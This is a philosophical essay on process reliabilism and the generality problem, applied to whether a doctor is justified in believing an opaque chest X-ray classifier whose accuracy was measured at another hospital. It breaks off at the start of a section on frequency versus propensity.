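# Process reliabilism and justified trust in the outputs of opaque machine learning systems

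## Justified belief, reliability and opaque models

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, set it out in 1979 with ordinary human processes in mind, such as seeing, remembering and reasoning. People now also form beliefs by reading the output of machine learning systems, which are programs that pick up patterns from large numbers of examples. A doctor sees the word "effusion" (fluid around the lung) next to a chest X-ray and believes that the patient has one. Nobody, including the programmers, can fully explain how the program got from the picture to the word. If justification depends on the process being reliable, and not on anyone understanding it, the doctor's belief can still be justified. But the program's reliability may have been measured only in another place,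 on other patients.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

A belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be. A belief can be true or justified without being both. A doctor who correctly guesses that a patient has a collapsed lung has a true belief but no justification for it. If the doctor instead studies a clear image carefully and is misled by a rare quirk of anatomy, the resulting belief is justified but false.

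A belief can be true without being knowledge. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of someone who believes for no good reason that the universe contains an even number of stars. Even if the belief is true, this person does not know it. Knowledge also requires something that connects the belief to the truth, which philosophers have traditionally called justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces this line of thought back to Plato. Since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, most philosophers have accepted that justified true belief is still not enough. In one of these cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, with no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is justified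 but true only by luck.

Justification is the more useful of the two notions for a doctor reading a model's output, because a person can have it without a guarantee of being right. It applies to beliefs as well as propositions, and whether a belief is justified depends partly on where it came from. Suppose Jones sees a blue jay in the back yard, and so has good grounds for the proposition that there is an animal in the yard. If Jones believes that proposition only because a notorious liar asserted it, the belief is still unjustified.

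Internalists and externalists disagree about whether it also matters that the believer can tell the process is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the view that if two thinkers are exactly alike on the inside, the same things are justified for both. Externalists deny this. Among internalists, accessibilists take "the inside" to mean whatever a thinker can discover by reflection, while mentalists take it to mean the thinker's whole mental life.

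Suppose two doctors have the same training and experiences and see the same words on their screens. One uses a program that is nearly always right, while the other uses one that went badly wrong after last night's software update. An internalist would say that both are equally justified in believing what they read. An externalist can say that only the first is, even though neither doctor could have noticed a difference. Beddor grants that this brings luck into justification and that some philosophers find it disconcerting. An externalist theory can require good reasons as well as a reliable process, since a theory counts as externalist if part of what it requires lies outside the mind.

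### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from the failures of earlier theories, several of which made justification depend on some feature of the belief at the moment of believing, such as the believer's inability to doubt it. Goldman's counterexample was a person so dazzled by the American presidency that no evidence from the Watergate affair could shake their faith in Nixon. That person is unable to doubt Nixon, but their belief in him is still unjustified. Goldman thought the fault lay in how the belief was formed. Wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalization all produce unjustified beliefs and are often wrong, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs.

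Beliefs seem to be more justified when the processes that form them are more reliable, too. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away. Similarly, Goldman holds that a belief about a population is better justified if it rests on a random or varied sample than if it rests on a biased one.

The theory has two main clauses, which Goldman numbers (6A) and (6B). In paraphrase:

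- **(6A)** If a belief results immediately from a reliable process that has no other beliefs among its inputs, the belief is justified.
- **(6B)** If a belief results immediately from a process that does have beliefs among its inputs, the belief is justified provided that the process is at least conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

A final clause rules out any other way for a belief to be justified. Seeing a cup on the table falls under (6A), and inferring from the cup that somebody has been in the room falls under (6B). Inference needs its own standard because even perfect logic can lead to false conclusions when the premises are false. The conditional reliability of a process is the share of its outputs that are true when all its inputs are true.

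Applied repeatedly, the clauses make a belief's justification depend on its history. A person may have forgotten the evidence for something they once had excellent reason to believe, and so be unable to defend it. On Goldman's view, memory may still have preserved the justification, and a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified.

Goldman declined to give a number for how reliable a process must be, arguing that the ordinary notion of justification is vague on this point and that a theory of it should be equally vague. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that more than half of the beliefs a process produces must be true, and presumably well over half. The vagueness is harmless for a single step but can matter in a long chain of inferences. If ten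 successive inferences each have a conditional reliability of 95%, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the conclusion is right only about 60% of the time. Yet under (6B) it is still justified if 95% is reliable enough at each step. Goldman acknowledged this problem in a note, replying that the ordinary notion developed without attention to such cases and that a more ambitious theory could tighten the clauses.

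Reliability is also a property of kinds of process, not single events. A process token, the forming of one belief on one occasion, ends in either truth or error. Only a process type, a general kind with many tokens, can be right 80% of the time. Every token belongs to many types, and the generality problem is the question of which type's reliability matters for justification. Goldman had no settled answer to it. He also did not decide whether a "tendency" to produce truths means the actual long-run frequency or what would happen in other realistic circumstances. People ordinarily assume that the frequency they have observed would roughly hold in both. That assumption is fair for human eyesight, but it is in dispute for a machine tested in one building and installed in another.

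Goldman revised his account again to handle people who ignore evidence against their beliefs. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old, but Jones's parents, whom Jones has every reason to trust, tell a false story about amnesia and invented memories. If Jones still believes the memories, the beliefs come from a reliable process but seem unjustified. The revised clause, (10), therefore adds the condition that the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it. Taking one's parents' testimony into account is such a process. A consideration that removes justification in this way is a defeater. For a doctor, a credible warning from the radiology department that the program misreads certain images could be a defeater.

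With some hesitation, Goldman also limited belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. An X-ray program is plainly outside it, so the theory applies instead to what the doctor does with the output. The doctor sees the word on the screen, and so has a justified belief about what the screen shows. The doctor then forms a belief about the patient from that belief, and this second step falls under (6B). If the doctor has read the screen correctly and accepts every output, the second step leads to a true belief exactly as often as the program is right.

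### How a learned model is trained and tested

The programs in question are mostly neural networks. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers make one. The researchers start with examples, each pairing an input, such as an image, with a label, which is the right answer for that input. The network is a mathematical function composed of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The researchers fix the number and arrangement of the units, give the weights initial values, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The simplest loss function scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A learning algorithm then changes the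 weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the average loss on the training examples. The trained model is the network with the final weights.

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new cases, since a large enough network can fit almost any data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that a deep network trained on white noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on anything new. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and score the finished model on those. Let *P* be the population of cases from which both sets come, and (*X*, *Y*) an input and its label picked at random from *P*. The accuracy of a model *f* is the probability that *f*(*X*) = *Y*. The share of test cases that the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of that probability, and with many test cases it is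 unlikely to be far off. This holds only if nobody used the test set to choose the model. Strictly speaking, a test set can be used only once, because researchers who look at the test score, adjust the model and test again on the same cases will tend to overestimate its accuracy.

The estimate also applies only to *P*, the test distribution from which the labelled test cases are drawn. The population on which people use the model is the deployment distribution, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Grote and colleagues stress that the statistical guarantee no longer holds under such a shift. Accuracy may hold up or collapse, and the test score alone does not show which. Their examples of how shift arises include the mutation of the COVID-19 virus, after which many early symptoms lost their predictive value.

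Chest X-rays are a well-studied case. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four large public collections and found that performance fell substantially when they tested the networks on the other three. They also trained a model to recognise which collection an image came from, and it was almost never wrong. Scanners, processing software and local practices evidently leave traces in the images that a network can exploit. In collections from intensive care, tubes and drains often appear in the images of very sick patients, so a network may learn to associate the tube with the disease. It would then do well on similar images but worse where tubes are rarer.

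Labels can also be wrong. In most of the large collections, software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and it makes mistakes with negation. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report in which the radiologist found no sign of pneumonia but the software assigned the label "pneumonia". A test score measures agreement with the labels, so it measures accuracy only as far as the labels are right. Better labels require expert time or further examinations. Hospitals seldom have them for daily work, where the program is useful mainly because the right answers aren't already known.

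### Opacity

Opacity makes it hard to get round the missing labels by looking inside the model to see whether it works in a way that should carry over. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

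Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person or team could check. The same is true of neural networks. A network's owners can print out every weight and repeat any single multiplication by hand, but they lack an account of which patterns in the world the weights have captured. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity and distinguish it from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how training produced those weights. Learning opacity remains even with full access to the training run. In later work Humphreys spoke of "representational opacity" in deep networks. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains, the intermediate quantities that a network computes may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. For example, a radiologist looks for a blunted angle at the base of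 the lung, but there may be no number in the network that represents it.

By itself the definition is easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) remarks that the way books are bound is opaque in this sense to many people, who read books without worry. How much the definition covers depends on which elements of a process count as "relevant". Humphreys allowed that this varies with the kind of process, and noted an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know how it works to trust its readings. For justified belief, the relevant elements are the steps that affect whether the result is right. Even on that reading, a deep network is opaque to the doctor who uses it and to its designers. A reliabilist can accept this and deny that it matters. Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, a version of the theory made for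 algorithms, starts from this position.

Attempts to explain the outputs of opaque models have had limited success. Many medical programs come with a saliency map, a coloured overlay of the regions that most influenced the output, on the theory that a reader will notice when the highlighted region makes no sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on images from one American hospital and applied to images from other hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how well one can tell right outputs from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the model's own confidence, the score was usually between 0.6 and 0.7 for positive findings. Adding a measure of how far the map concentrated on the chest never raised the score by more than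 about 0.01, and it lowered the score for one network at the Vietnamese hospitals.

### A classifier at two hospitals

An invented case shows how these ideas fit together. Hospital A has a classifier, a model that sorts chest X-rays by whether they show a certain disease. Its staff test the classifier on 2,000 correctly labelled images that were not used to train it. Most are standard images taken in the X-ray room. The rest were taken with a portable machine at the bedsides of patients too ill to move.

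| Images at hospital A | Number | Classifier right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,600 | 1,568 | 98% |
| Portable | 400 | 332 | 83% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

Hospital B then installs the same classifier. At B, four images in five are portable, and nobody has labels for any of them.

These numbers are invented but realistic. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, checked two commercial programs against CT scans at a hospital in Ankara, where 80.7% of the images were standard and 19.3% portable. Among images that showed no disease in the lung's air spaces, the first program correctly left 94.8% of standard images and 82.1% of portable ones unmarked. The second program caught 72.3% of visible effusions on standard images but only 44.7% on portable ones. They advise hospitals to consider their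 own mix of images before relying on an overall figure.

The mix of views varies between hospitals. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, 38.4% of images at the training hospital were taken from front to back, as portable images usually are. At Stanford the share was 83.7%, although only 202 images there had the view on record. One network's rate of detecting fluid in the lungs dropped from 42% at the training hospital to under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well. The problem was the cut-off score for calling an image positive, which the researchers had tuned at the training hospital. On the Vietnamese images the ranking improved, probably because the labels there were cleaner. A shift is therefore a reason to doubt an old test score, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

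Errors of this kind are mostly hard to notice because a wrong output looks no less confident than a right one. Suppose a doctor at hospital B sees an image alongside the classifier's verdict and believes the verdict. It may be true, but is the doctor's belief justified, and could the doctor tell whether it is?

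## The problem of saying which process produced a belief

Reliabilism can't settle whether the doctor at hospital B had a justified belief until someone solves the generality problem. The process that produced the belief can be described as trusting a computer, believing this classifier, or believing this classifier about a portable image, and these types of process may produce true beliefs at very different rates. Goldman left open which type determines whether the belief is justified, and critics have since made the problem one of the main reasons for rejecting the theory.

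### What a solution has to do

The best-known statement of the objection is Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple near the house. The belief is plainly justified. The process that produced it can be described as vision, as judging a species by the shape of a leaf, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last of these usually fails, but it worked for Smith because the obstruction was a pane of glass.

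With so many types to choose from, a reliabilist could pick one whose success rate fits the verdict that everyone already accepts. Conee and Feldman compare this to a theory that horses win races by being of "the suitable type". The theory has no content if the theorist names the suitable type only after each race.

They therefore set three conditions on a solution. One general rule must select the type in every case where there is a fact about justification, although the rule may be vague where justification itself is vague. The types it selects must have success rates that plausibly match how justified the resulting beliefs are. Finally, the rule must stay true to reliabilism, so it can't borrow a verdict about justification from some other theory. If someone recognised only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", the verdicts might be sensible,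 but the quality of the evidence alone would determine them.

A rule for choosing the process type can fail by picking types that are too narrow or too broad. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, use Feldman's names for the two failures. In the single case problem, the type is so narrow that it covers only one event, and its success rate is 100% or zero depending on whether that one belief is true. In the no-distinction problem, the type is so broad that it groups together beliefs that are obviously not equally justified. Dutant and Olsson add that a rule need not pick a single type, as long as the types it allows are all reliable or all unreliable.

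### Narrower types and thinner data

The classifier's test results at hospital A show how much depends on the choice of process. Suppose ten of the 400 portable images were of children, and the classifier was right about six of those ten. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that produces ranges containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Type of process | Test images | Classifier right | Share right | 95% interval |
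|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing this classifier | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 94% to 96% |
| Believing it about portable images | 400 | 332 | 83% | 79% to 87% |
| Believing it about portable images of children | 10 | 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

If the doctor at hospital B is looking at a portable image of a child, the bottom row fits the case best, but it covers only ten images. The classifier's true accuracy on such images could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. It may be no worse on children than on adults. It classified 326 of the other 390 portable images correctly, or 84%, and if that were also its true rate on children, it would still misclassify four or more of ten images about one time in fifteen. To estimate a rate near 60% to within five points either way, the hospital would need about 370 such images.

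The choice between the top two rows matters only for some standards of reliability. If justification requires a process to be right 80% of the time, believing the classifier and believing it about portable images are both reliable enough, but only the first meets a 90% standard. The interval for children includes values above and below 80%, so we can't tell from the data whether that type meets the lower standard.

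One could narrow the type further, to children under five, then to those with a chest drain, and finally to this one image. The type would then have one member and a success rate of either 100% or zero, so a lucky guess would count as perfectly reliable. The staff at hospital B could learn that rate only by finding out whether the patient has the disease, and then they would not need the classifier.

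Narrow types can mislead even when they have many members. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Smith and Jones both recognise an elm from the tiny notches on a leaf's edge. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms, counts the notches, divides by six, and gets nine. Only elms have that number of notches, so the type "believing that a tree is an elm on seeing exactly this pattern" is perfectly reliable for both. Yet Jones's method is superstition, and reliabilism was supposed to distinguish it from Smith's. Similarly, a network that has learned to associate chest drains with disease does very well if it is assessed only on images in which the two occur together.

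A more radical response is to stop looking for a single type. Wunderlich, whose proposal Dutant and Olsson summarise, assigns each belief a list of success rates, one for each type. For the doctor, the list would include 95%, 83% and whatever the true rate for children is. The list is not arbitrary, but it does not settle whether the doctor is justified when some rates are high enough and others aren't.

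### Typing by ordinary description

Another approach identifies the process by how people would normally describe what the believer did. Most would say that Smith saw the tree, and few would mention that it was a Tuesday. Conee and Feldman reply that ordinary language has too many descriptions of the same event and that most of them are too coarse. For example, someone could form beliefs from a quick glance about whether there is a tree in the yard and how many leaves it has, but a quick glance is enough to tell only the first.

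Olsson and Jönsson use evidence from psychology to answer the worry that a process can be described in too many ways. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people strongly prefer names at a middle level of generality. Shown a Labrador, they say "dog" rather than "animal" or "Labrador". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of the 540 answers in one of these studies used the same middle-level word. Jönsson then showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. Beddor reports that for 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up experiment, some participants rated how reliable the character's process was and others rated how justified the belief was, and their ratings were strongly correlated.

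Most people, if asked how the doctor came to believe that the patient has the disease, would probably answer "the computer said so". The process type this describes is at its narrowest "believing this classifier", and it could easily be broad enough to cover all diagnostic software, good and bad. Nobody would naturally answer that the doctor believed a classifier about a portable image of a child. Jönsson's results are good evidence that people agree in how they describe such processes and that their judgements of reliability and justification correlate. But the results do not show that the description people prefer is specific enough to distinguish the cases in which the classifier does well from those in which it does badly.

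Some conversations allow a finer description of the process. Mark Heller argued that the context in which people call a process reliable determines which type they mean. Conee and Feldman accept this for some cases. Suppose Jones says that an old car can be started by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. If Jones then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process Jones means. If radiologists at hospital B have just been discussing portable images, "believing the classifier" may mean believing it about portable images. But most conversations do not narrow the options like this, and speakers can be wrong about how a belief came about. Conee and Feldman imagine someone who dismisses Smith's identification of a bird because Smith barely glimpsed it. Smith in fact recognised the bird's song, so the reliability of judging birds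 from brief glimpses is irrelevant.

### Typing by evidence and by mental steps

Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type of process is "producing a belief that *p* based on evidence *E*". His proposal groups Smith's belief with other beliefs based on the same kind of evidence. When a user simply believes a model, the evidence is that the model gave a certain output. So the doctor's process type is producing a belief that the disease is present based on the classifier's positive output.

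This process type covers standard and portable images of both adults and children, because a doctor who relies on the output alone has the same evidence in every case. It leaves out cases in which the classifier reports no disease. If *p* stands for "the disease is present", the relevant rate is therefore the share of the classifier's positive reports that are correct, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. When a disease is rare, the classifier can be right about 95% of all images and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

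Comesaña's rule also has an odd result when two doctors believe the same output about the same image but know different amounts. The first has heard only that the classifier did well in testing. The second has seen hospital A's figures and notices that the image is portable, but believes the output anyway. The second doctor's evidence includes the fact that the image is portable, so if the classifier's reports are less often right on portable images, as in the overall figures, the second doctor's belief belongs to a type with a lower success rate. Under the rule, the less informed doctor's belief is then better justified. An internalist may accept this, since new evidence can weaken a justification. A reliabilist has more trouble explaining why not knowing about a weakness in the method should place a belief in a more reliable type.

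The most detailed proposal, Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters*, takes its process types from cognitive psychology. Lyons defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. One person might find the product of two numbers by looking it up in a table and another by repeated addition, and psychologists treat these as different processes. They also don't divide processes indefinitely. They may separate recognising faces from recognising other things, but nobody thinks that people use one process to recognise ukuleles and another to recognise candles.

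Algorithms alone sort processes too coarsely, since a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one and make more mistakes. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. Two events belong to the same type if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values. Beddor applies this to Smith. The type is something like visual recognition of natural objects with a certain strength of light, size of retinal image and distribution of attention, rather than "vision" or "vision on a Tuesday".

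Despite that detail, the rule gives a broad process type for the doctor. The doctor reads a word and accepts it, whether or not the X-ray came from a portable machine. Fatigue might be a parameter because it changes how the doctor reads, but the kind of image is not one if the doctor ignores it.

A recent argument about testimony from AI systems generalises the point. Some accounts classify a belief-forming process by the user's evidence, by ordinary descriptions or by the user's mental steps. They all treat every case of simply believing a given model as the same type of process. But the things that make a model fail, such as an image unlike any in its training data, usually make no difference to a user who sees only the output. A reliabilist therefore can't use these accounts to separate cases where the model is more accurate from cases where it is less accurate, and might instead keep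 the broad type but measure its reliability over a smaller range of cases.

In Lyons's case, this argument depends on leaving the classifier out of the process. Lyons counts lighting as a parameter partly because the inputs that reach the eye in dim light differ in general ways from those in bright light. A portable X-ray machine affects a classifier's inputs in much the same way. If the doctor and the classifier together made up one process, the kind of image could be a parameter, and the relevant rate would be 83%. But Lyons's parameters are psychological, and Goldman's original theory also limits the process to the nervous system. A reliabilist who wants the finer type has to include the classifier in the process and explain why the process doesn't also include the X-ray equipment or the team that labelled the training images.

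### Typing by statistics

James Beebe's proposal does divide the process where accuracy changes. As Dutant and Olsson explain it, Beebe begins by requiring that all members of a type solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. This leaves many candidates, because adding "on a Wednesday" to an acceptable type gives another acceptable type. Beebe then uses statistics to choose among them. A feature *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

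P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*).

A type is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it further. The type that counts is the broadest homogeneous one to which the event belongs.

At hospital A, believing the classifier leads to a true belief 95% of the time, but only 83% of the time on portable images. Whether an image is portable is therefore relevant, and the process type has to be divided. If the classifier really is worse on children, the type has to be divided again. The day of the week presumably makes no difference, so it can be ignored. The right type depends on the true rates, whether or not anyone has measured them, so the staff of both hospitals may have no means of identifying it.

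The division continues past the point where Beebe needs it to stop, until it separates true beliefs from false ones. Dutant and Olsson proved this by considering the part of *T* that contains all and only the events that end in true beliefs, which Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, calls *T+*. Its success rate is 100%, so no feature can divide it into parts with different rates, and it is therefore homogeneous. Any broader part of *T* that contains *T+* also contains some false beliefs, so belonging to *T+* is a relevant feature that divides it. This makes *T+* the broadest homogeneous type for every true belief, and by the same reasoning the false beliefs form a type with a success rate of zero. Of the 2,000 outputs at hospital A, 1,900 would belong to a perfectly reliable type and 100 to a perfectly unreliable one. A belief would be reliably formed exactly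 when it was true, so there could be no justified false beliefs.

Dutant and Olsson tried several repairs. One counts only differences in rate that are large or that cross some threshold, but every true belief still comes from a reliable type and every false belief from an unreliable one. Another bans features that one can't identify without referring to the outcome. This excludes "ends in a true belief" but not every feature that has the same effect. Their example for Smith is being near DNA that only maples have. An example for the classifier is having a file number on a list of the 1,900 images. A third repair admits only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws, but a single event belongs to many natural kinds too.

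Kampa's own fix is to count a narrower type only if it differs from the broader one in the problem it solves, the procedure it uses or the kind of system that carries it out. Suppose a type has five members, three of which produce true beliefs. Beebe's rule splits them into two types, one 100% reliable and the other 0%. Kampa's rule doesn't allow this split if both groups solve the same problem with the same procedure and kind of system, so all five belong to one type that is 60% reliable.

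An obvious objection is that the rule now also ignores the conditions in which a process operates, such as good light, which a reliabilist surely has to take into account. Kampa replies that the inputs partly define the problem a process solves, so a change in conditions can change the problem. This makes the rule hard to apply to the classifier. If portable images pose a different problem from standard ones, the relevant rate is 83%, but portable images of children are different inputs too, as are those of children with chest drains. If all X-rays pose the same problem, the rate is again 95%. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, a reply in *Episteme*, argues that Kampa's proposal fails on either interpretation, because one produces process types that are far too narrow and the other leaves unclear what reliabilism implies about particular beliefs.

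Doctors often combine an output with a patient's history, symptoms and blood tests, which may make it even harder to find a suitable type. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describes a historian who concludes that an ancient king freed a group of slaves. The evidence is two chronicles, a pamphlet, and pottery that carries the king's name and a message of thanks. No single item establishes the conclusion, but together they support it strongly. Baker-Hytch argues that in such cases no type gives the right verdict, so no rule for selecting one can help. "Inferring the best explanation" covers both good and bad historians, while a type defined by these four items may never have another member. A diagnosis that draws on a classifier and six other findings raises the same difficulty, although similar cases recur in medicine more than they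 do in ancient history.

### Processes that change

The problem might seem easier for computer programs. Psychologists still argue about how people recognise faces, whereas an engineer can write down every step a classifier takes and run it again on the same image. "This classifier" can mean one exact set of weights, one way of preparing the image and one cut-off score.

However, an exact description of what happened does not determine how broadly to define the process. Conee and Feldman give the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. The same events are a case of boiling water at sea-level pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. All three descriptions are accurate, and nothing in physics makes one of them the real process. Similarly, a complete record of the classifier's arithmetic describes both a case of classifying an X-ray from a portable machine and a case of classifying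 an X-ray.

Language models add further choices. Their answers depend on the prompt, which consists of the instructions and question they receive, and a developer or hospital may add standing instructions that the doctor never sees. Two hospitals might use the same model, with the same code, but give it different instructions. They are using one process on different inputs if the prompt counts as part of the input, but two processes if it counts as part of the procedure.

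Many language models also choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. If a model answers a question correctly in seven runs out of ten, the type "asking this model this question" has a success rate of 70%, even though it covers only one question. The rate becomes 100% or zero only if the type also fixes the random numbers used in a particular run. This randomness therefore allows a very narrow type to have a meaningful success rate, but it also adds one more level at which to type the process.

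Updates raise a different difficulty, because the process can change while its name and interface stay the same. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters identical details for two patients into a diagnostic system, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses from identical details on the same day if each has updated its copy of the system on its own patients. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for experts' inability to tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. The effects of an update are hard to predict because neural networks are sensitive to small changes in training. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

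A classifier's overall accuracy can stay the same after an update even if its errors change substantially. Suppose an update corrects all 100 of the classifier's mistakes on hospital A's test images and introduces 100 new ones, all on portable images. The classifier is still right about 1,900 of the 2,000 images, but it now gets only 300 of the 400 portable images right, so its accuracy on them has fallen from 83% to 75%. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score that would reveal some of this change by measuring the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 1,800 out of 1,900, or about 95%. A high score means that users will meet few new errors, but it doesn't show which patients those errors affect.

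If the doctor doesn't know about the update, the beliefs before and after it belong to the same type on accounts based only on the user, because the doctor has the same evidence, goes through the same mental steps, and would give the same description. If each version instead counts as a separate process, the old test results belong to a process that nobody uses any more. Hatherley also notes that developers often fail to revise their documentation after an update. Some systems update continuously as new data come in, so each version may handle only a handful of patients. Types defined by version would then be nearly as narrow as single cases.

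People change too, including the experts others rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing a weather forecast, which is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago. Hatherley accepts that human experts change their views without telling anyone, but points out that we can ask them why. Experts are also less likely than a network to change their answers drastically after a little new training.

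### Whether every theory has the problem

Many philosophers respond that the generality problem is no special reason to reject reliabilism because its rivals face it too. Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief has to say what a belief is based on, and that any attempt to do so leads to the generality problem or something very like it. Conee and Feldman are evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. They also need the notion of basing, because a person can have excellent evidence for something and still believe it out of wishful thinking. If evidentialists may take this notion for granted, so may reliabilists, who can use it to specify the type of process that produced a belief. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* disagrees, arguing that Comesaña's version of reliabilism leads to new wrong verdicts and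 that evidentialism has no parallel problem.

Michael Bishop's version of the problem concerns people who reflect on their own reasoning. A person may be justified in believing something partly because they know they reached it by a reliable kind of reasoning. Any theory that allows this has to say which kind of reasoning the person used. Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories.

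In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman extends the problem beyond theories of belief. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry, watching her, can't specify how she grips the ball or chooses an angle. He can still correctly conclude that she has some reliable way of shooting, and Goldman thinks the same is true of people who judge a belief-forming process to be reliable. This is convincing as long as Geraldine keeps shooting under similar conditions, because then most reasonable ways of describing her technique pick out shots with about the same success rate. It is less helpful if she moves to an outdoor court in a strong wind. Hospital B is more like the windy court, since four in five of its images are of the kind the classifier gets wrong more often.

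Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. To estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation, a doctor can use the survival rate for all patients, for patients of the same age, or for patients of the same age with the same heart condition, and these rates will differ. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, and that the versions that escape it give too little guidance to be useful. Hatherley describes the same problem in comparisons of doctors with machine learning systems. The result can differ between the whole population, a local community and patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level.

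These parallels make the generality problem look less like a mistake peculiar to reliabilism, but they don't supply the missing type. The usual practical advice, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but this doesn't supply it either. At hospital A that class is portable images, since ten children are too few. If the hospital then collected 400 images of children, the recommended class would change. This is reasonable for someone who wants the best available estimate, but strange as an account of what makes the doctor's belief justified, because the classifier would be no better or worse at reading children's X-rays than before.

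Evidentialists face part of this problem too. When Smith sees a maple, the evidence is how the tree looks, and there may be no need to consider frequencies. But a doctor who has read only hospital A's results has evidence that consists almost entirely of frequencies. The classifier was right about 95% of images, 83% of portable images and six out of ten portable images of children, and an evidentialist has to say how strongly these results support a belief about one child. Evidentialists do have an option that reliabilists lack. They can use a statistical estimate that combines the results for children with those for other portable images, giving more weight to the children's results as the number of those images grows. The estimate will fall between the 60% success rate for children and the 84% rate for the others. It can be a sensible measure of how strongly the evidence supports the belief,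 even if it isn't the success rate of any type of process.

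## Over which cases reliability is counted

Even if everyone agreed that the doctor's process type is "believing this classifier", that type would have more than one success rate. At hospital A the classifier reads 95% of images correctly. At hospital B four images in five are portable, so if it is as accurate on each kind of image as it was at A, it reads 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 83% = 86% of them correctly. If the two hospitals are its only users and read equal numbers of images, its overall success rate is 90.5%. A reliabilist who requires 90% has to choose a range of evaluation, the set of cases over which to count successes, before deciding whether the doctor at hospital B is justified.

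### Frequency and propensity

In 1979 Goldman did not choose between two readings of "tendency", known as frequency and propensity. Frequency is the share of the beliefs a process actually produces that are true, while propensity is the share that would be true across some range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. The two can differ widely when a process is seldom used. Suppose hospital B tried the classifier on three images, got three right answers, and then stopped using it. Its frequency of success there would stay at 100%, but a classifier with a propensity of only 60% would get all three right more than one time in five.

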